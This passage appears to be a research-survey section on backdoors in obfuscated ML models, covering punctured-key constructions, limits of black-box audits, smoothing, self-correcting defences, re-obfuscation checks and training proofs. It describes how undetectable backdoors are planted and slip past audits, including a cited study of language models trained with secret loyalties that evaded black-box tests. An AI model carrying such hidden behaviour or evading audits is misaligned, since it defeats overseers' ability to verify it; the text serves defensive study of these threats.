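iO makes some functions impossible to defend. In the proof by Christiano and colleagues, f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a secret key K. To build f\*, the attacker "punctures" the key at x\*. The punctured key still computes the function everywhere else, but reveals nothing about its value at x\*. The attacker writes the opposite answer for x\* into the circuit and obfuscates it.

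The proof again uses an intermediate circuit, which contains the punctured key and the correct answer for x\*. This circuit computes the same function as f, so iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable. Swapping the correct answer for the wrong one is also undetectable, because the correct answer looks like a random bit to anyone who has only the punctured key. So even a defender who has the code and the trigger can do hardly better than guess whether the model's answer on the trigger is correct.

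This rules out an efficient defence for all circuits, but the example it relies on is a function that nobody can learn by querying it. An ordinary loan classifier is probably much easier to imitate. A defence that trains new models on the classifier's answers needs only queries, so it might work on an obfuscated copy. It would take a lot of computation, though, and the new models would sometimes disagree with the original on difficult but honest applications, causing false alarms.

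Obfuscation would block faster defences that look at how the function reaches its answer. Christiano and colleagues give one for decision trees. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, the trigger generally has to pass through unusually many of the tree's yes-or-no questions, so the defender can count them. This takes no longer than running the tree once, but a defender with an obfuscated tree could not see the questions.

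### What auditors lose

Auditors look for many faults besides backdoors, and obfuscation would limit them to queries, as it would attackers. Going by the classification in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, they could still use test sets, handwritten attacks, automated searches that need no gradients, and attacks developed on other models. They would lose access to gradients and internal states, and they could no longer fine-tune the model to bring out its dormant abilities.

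The paper argues that black-box tests are unreliable at finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, such as jailbreaks and backdoors. Auditors also cannot study a model separately from its filters, so when the system gives no dangerous answer, they cannot easily tell whether the model would have given one without the filters. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

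An experiment with unobfuscated models supports this concern. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) trained language models to secretly serve a particular party under certain conditions. Five fixed black-box tests detected the loyalty in 0% of cases, even when the auditors knew what conditions activated it, unless they also knew whom the model served. Automated audits that held whole conversations with the models also could not reliably tell the loyal ones from ordinary ones. These backdoors had no cryptographic protection, so an auditor with the weights might do better, but the experiment did not test this.

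The value of deeper access depends on the task. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found that for some audits, a model's outputs can be about as informative as its internal states if the auditor has enough data and computing power. In its tests of lie detection in language models, most of the benefit of deeper access came from the last hidden layer, which an obfuscated model would also hide. Access to internal states did not seem to help with kinds of deception the detector had not been trained on.

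*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that the results reflect how the system behaves in use. An obfuscated model that customers can query as often as they like meets this minimum. Querying may be enough to find many everyday faults, such as poor accuracy for one group of applicants, but it cannot rule out a rare behaviour that somebody has deliberately hidden.

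### Noise and smoothing

Customers can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that adding noise to the input would defeat their construction, because it would scramble the digits that hold the trigger. The bank could randomize the last 12 digits of each number. For a language model, a second model could correct the spelling of every prompt. Both methods work on an obfuscated model, since the customer applies them before the input reaches it. But Kalavasis and colleagues say that a dishonest developer could modify the backdoor to get past such fixes.

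Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse a more general method called smoothing. The customer runs the model on several noisy copies of the input and averages the answers. If two inputs are much closer together than the typical size σ of the noise, their averages will be nearly the same, whatever the developer has done to the model. The customer can therefore guarantee that the smoothed system is robust to small changes, even though nobody can certify the underlying model. The number of queries per input does not grow with the size of the model.

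The guarantee covers only changes much smaller than σ, and more noise makes the answers less accurate. A developer who knows σ can design a trigger that needs larger changes, or use an error-correcting code so that the trigger survives the noise.

Smoothing also cannot ensure that the stable answer is correct. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that a dishonest developer can corrupt the answers for a neighbourhood of inputs. For example, the model could reject a disfavoured applicant's application and every other application that closely resembles it. Averaging over that neighbourhood would return the same wrong answer, and the corruption would hardly change the model's overall accuracy.

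### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this problem by querying the model on inputs far from the suspicious one. They compare the approach to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. The approach comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program P adds numbers modulo n, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, choose a random number u and compute

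P( P(x + u) + P(y − u) ).

The u cancels out, so the result is x + y if all three additions are right, which happens about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. None of the calls has to add x and y directly, so an error on that particular input doesn't prevent the method from finding the right answer.

The same approach works for a model that predicts a number, if the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. To get the answer for a suspicious input x\*, the customer chooses two random inputs on a straight line with it. If the model returns 10 at a distance of 1 from x\* and 12 at a distance of 2 in the same direction, the answer at x\* should be 8. The customer repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. Each input in a pair, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over all permitted inputs,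 so an accurate model must be right about most of them, wherever the developer has hidden a backdoor.

This procedure needs only queries, so obfuscation would not interfere with it. It also needs no training data, and the number of queries does not depend on how many numbers an input contains. But extrapolating magnifies errors. In the basic version, for an input of n numbers, an answer accurate to within δ requires a model accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For the loan application with 54 numbers, an answer accurate to within 0.1 would require a model accurate to within about 0.00009.

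Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have similar results for polynomials, and can produce a complete clean model when the true labels follow certain simple rules, such as a shallow decision tree. They make no security assumption about the model, and the customer can check its average accuracy with a modest random sample. But they assume that the real-world task has a suitable mathematical form, and their proofs require particular distributions of inputs. No such form is known for recognising photographs or answering questions, so the method does not yet extend to the models that developers would most want to obfuscate.

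### Auditing before obfuscation

Another option is to inspect the model before the developer obfuscates it. Christiano and colleagues note that anyone with the original, unpunctured key could easily detect their backdoor. More generally, an auditor who sees how a developer built a model may spot things that obfuscation would later hide. Auditors can also examine training data, documentation and internal test results, which obfuscation doesn't affect.

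Checking the plain model is not enough, because the developer could add a backdoor afterwards. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that comparing the plain model with the released file would not reveal the backdoor.

The developer can close this gap by giving the auditor the random bits the obfuscator used. The auditor obfuscates the audited circuit again with the same bits and checks that the result is identical to the released file. iO preserves a circuit's function whatever random bits it uses, so a dishonest developer could not introduce a backdoor by choosing the bits. The auditor can then sign a hash of the file so that customers can check that they have the same file.

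Customers would still have to trust the auditor to rerun the obfuscator honestly. A zero-knowledge proof, such as a zk-SNARK, could remove the need for this trust. The developer would first publish a commitment, a short string that fixes the audited circuit without disclosing it. The proof would show that the released file is an obfuscation of the committed circuit. In principle, standard cryptography can provide such a proof. But Bogdanov and colleagues note that zero-knowledge proofs for general statements are inefficient in practice, and this one would have to cover every step of an obfuscator that is already far too slow.

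A proof that the two programs match also doesn't reveal faults that the audit of the plain model missed, and some backdoors are undetectable even in the plain model. Bogdanov and colleagues construct one for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. The developer secretly chooses the matrix together with a vector z, such that adding z to any input barely changes the model's output. Two quite different inputs then get almost the same result, which is the reverse of the usual adversarial example and could let one image pass for another.

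Honest random matrices contain such vectors too, but finding one is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The dishonest matrix looks almost exactly like an honest one, even to someone with unlimited computing time. If n = 10,000 and m = 100, then ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, any test is at most about 10 percentage points more likely to flag the backdoored model than the honest one. The construction also requires that the later layers not stretch or shrink differences too much, and ordinary networks may not meet this requirement.

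Other researchers are extending undetectable backdoors to more practical models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives a way to plant a backdoor in a pre-trained image classifier so that no efficient test should detect it, assuming that sparse patterns in random data are hard to find. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports a backdoor in modern classifiers that survived several defences applied after training.

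An auditor could respond by checking the training as well. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss proofs that a developer ran an agreed training procedure correctly on agreed data. These proofs would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since a dishonest developer can plant some backdoors just by choosing those numbers. The customer could supply them, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. Producing the proofs takes considerably more work than the training. The proofs also help only if the customer can specify the procedure, and a bank often hires a consultancy because it does not know how to train a model.

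Outsiders who can only tamper with the training data are less of a threat. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise a trigger from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. The attack fails if the trigger is too hard to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

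Retraining this way does not require the original model's weights, so it could work even if the developer had obfuscated the model. But the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get before an attack. The result also does not cover a developer who controls the weights, the random numbers used in training or the obfuscation step.
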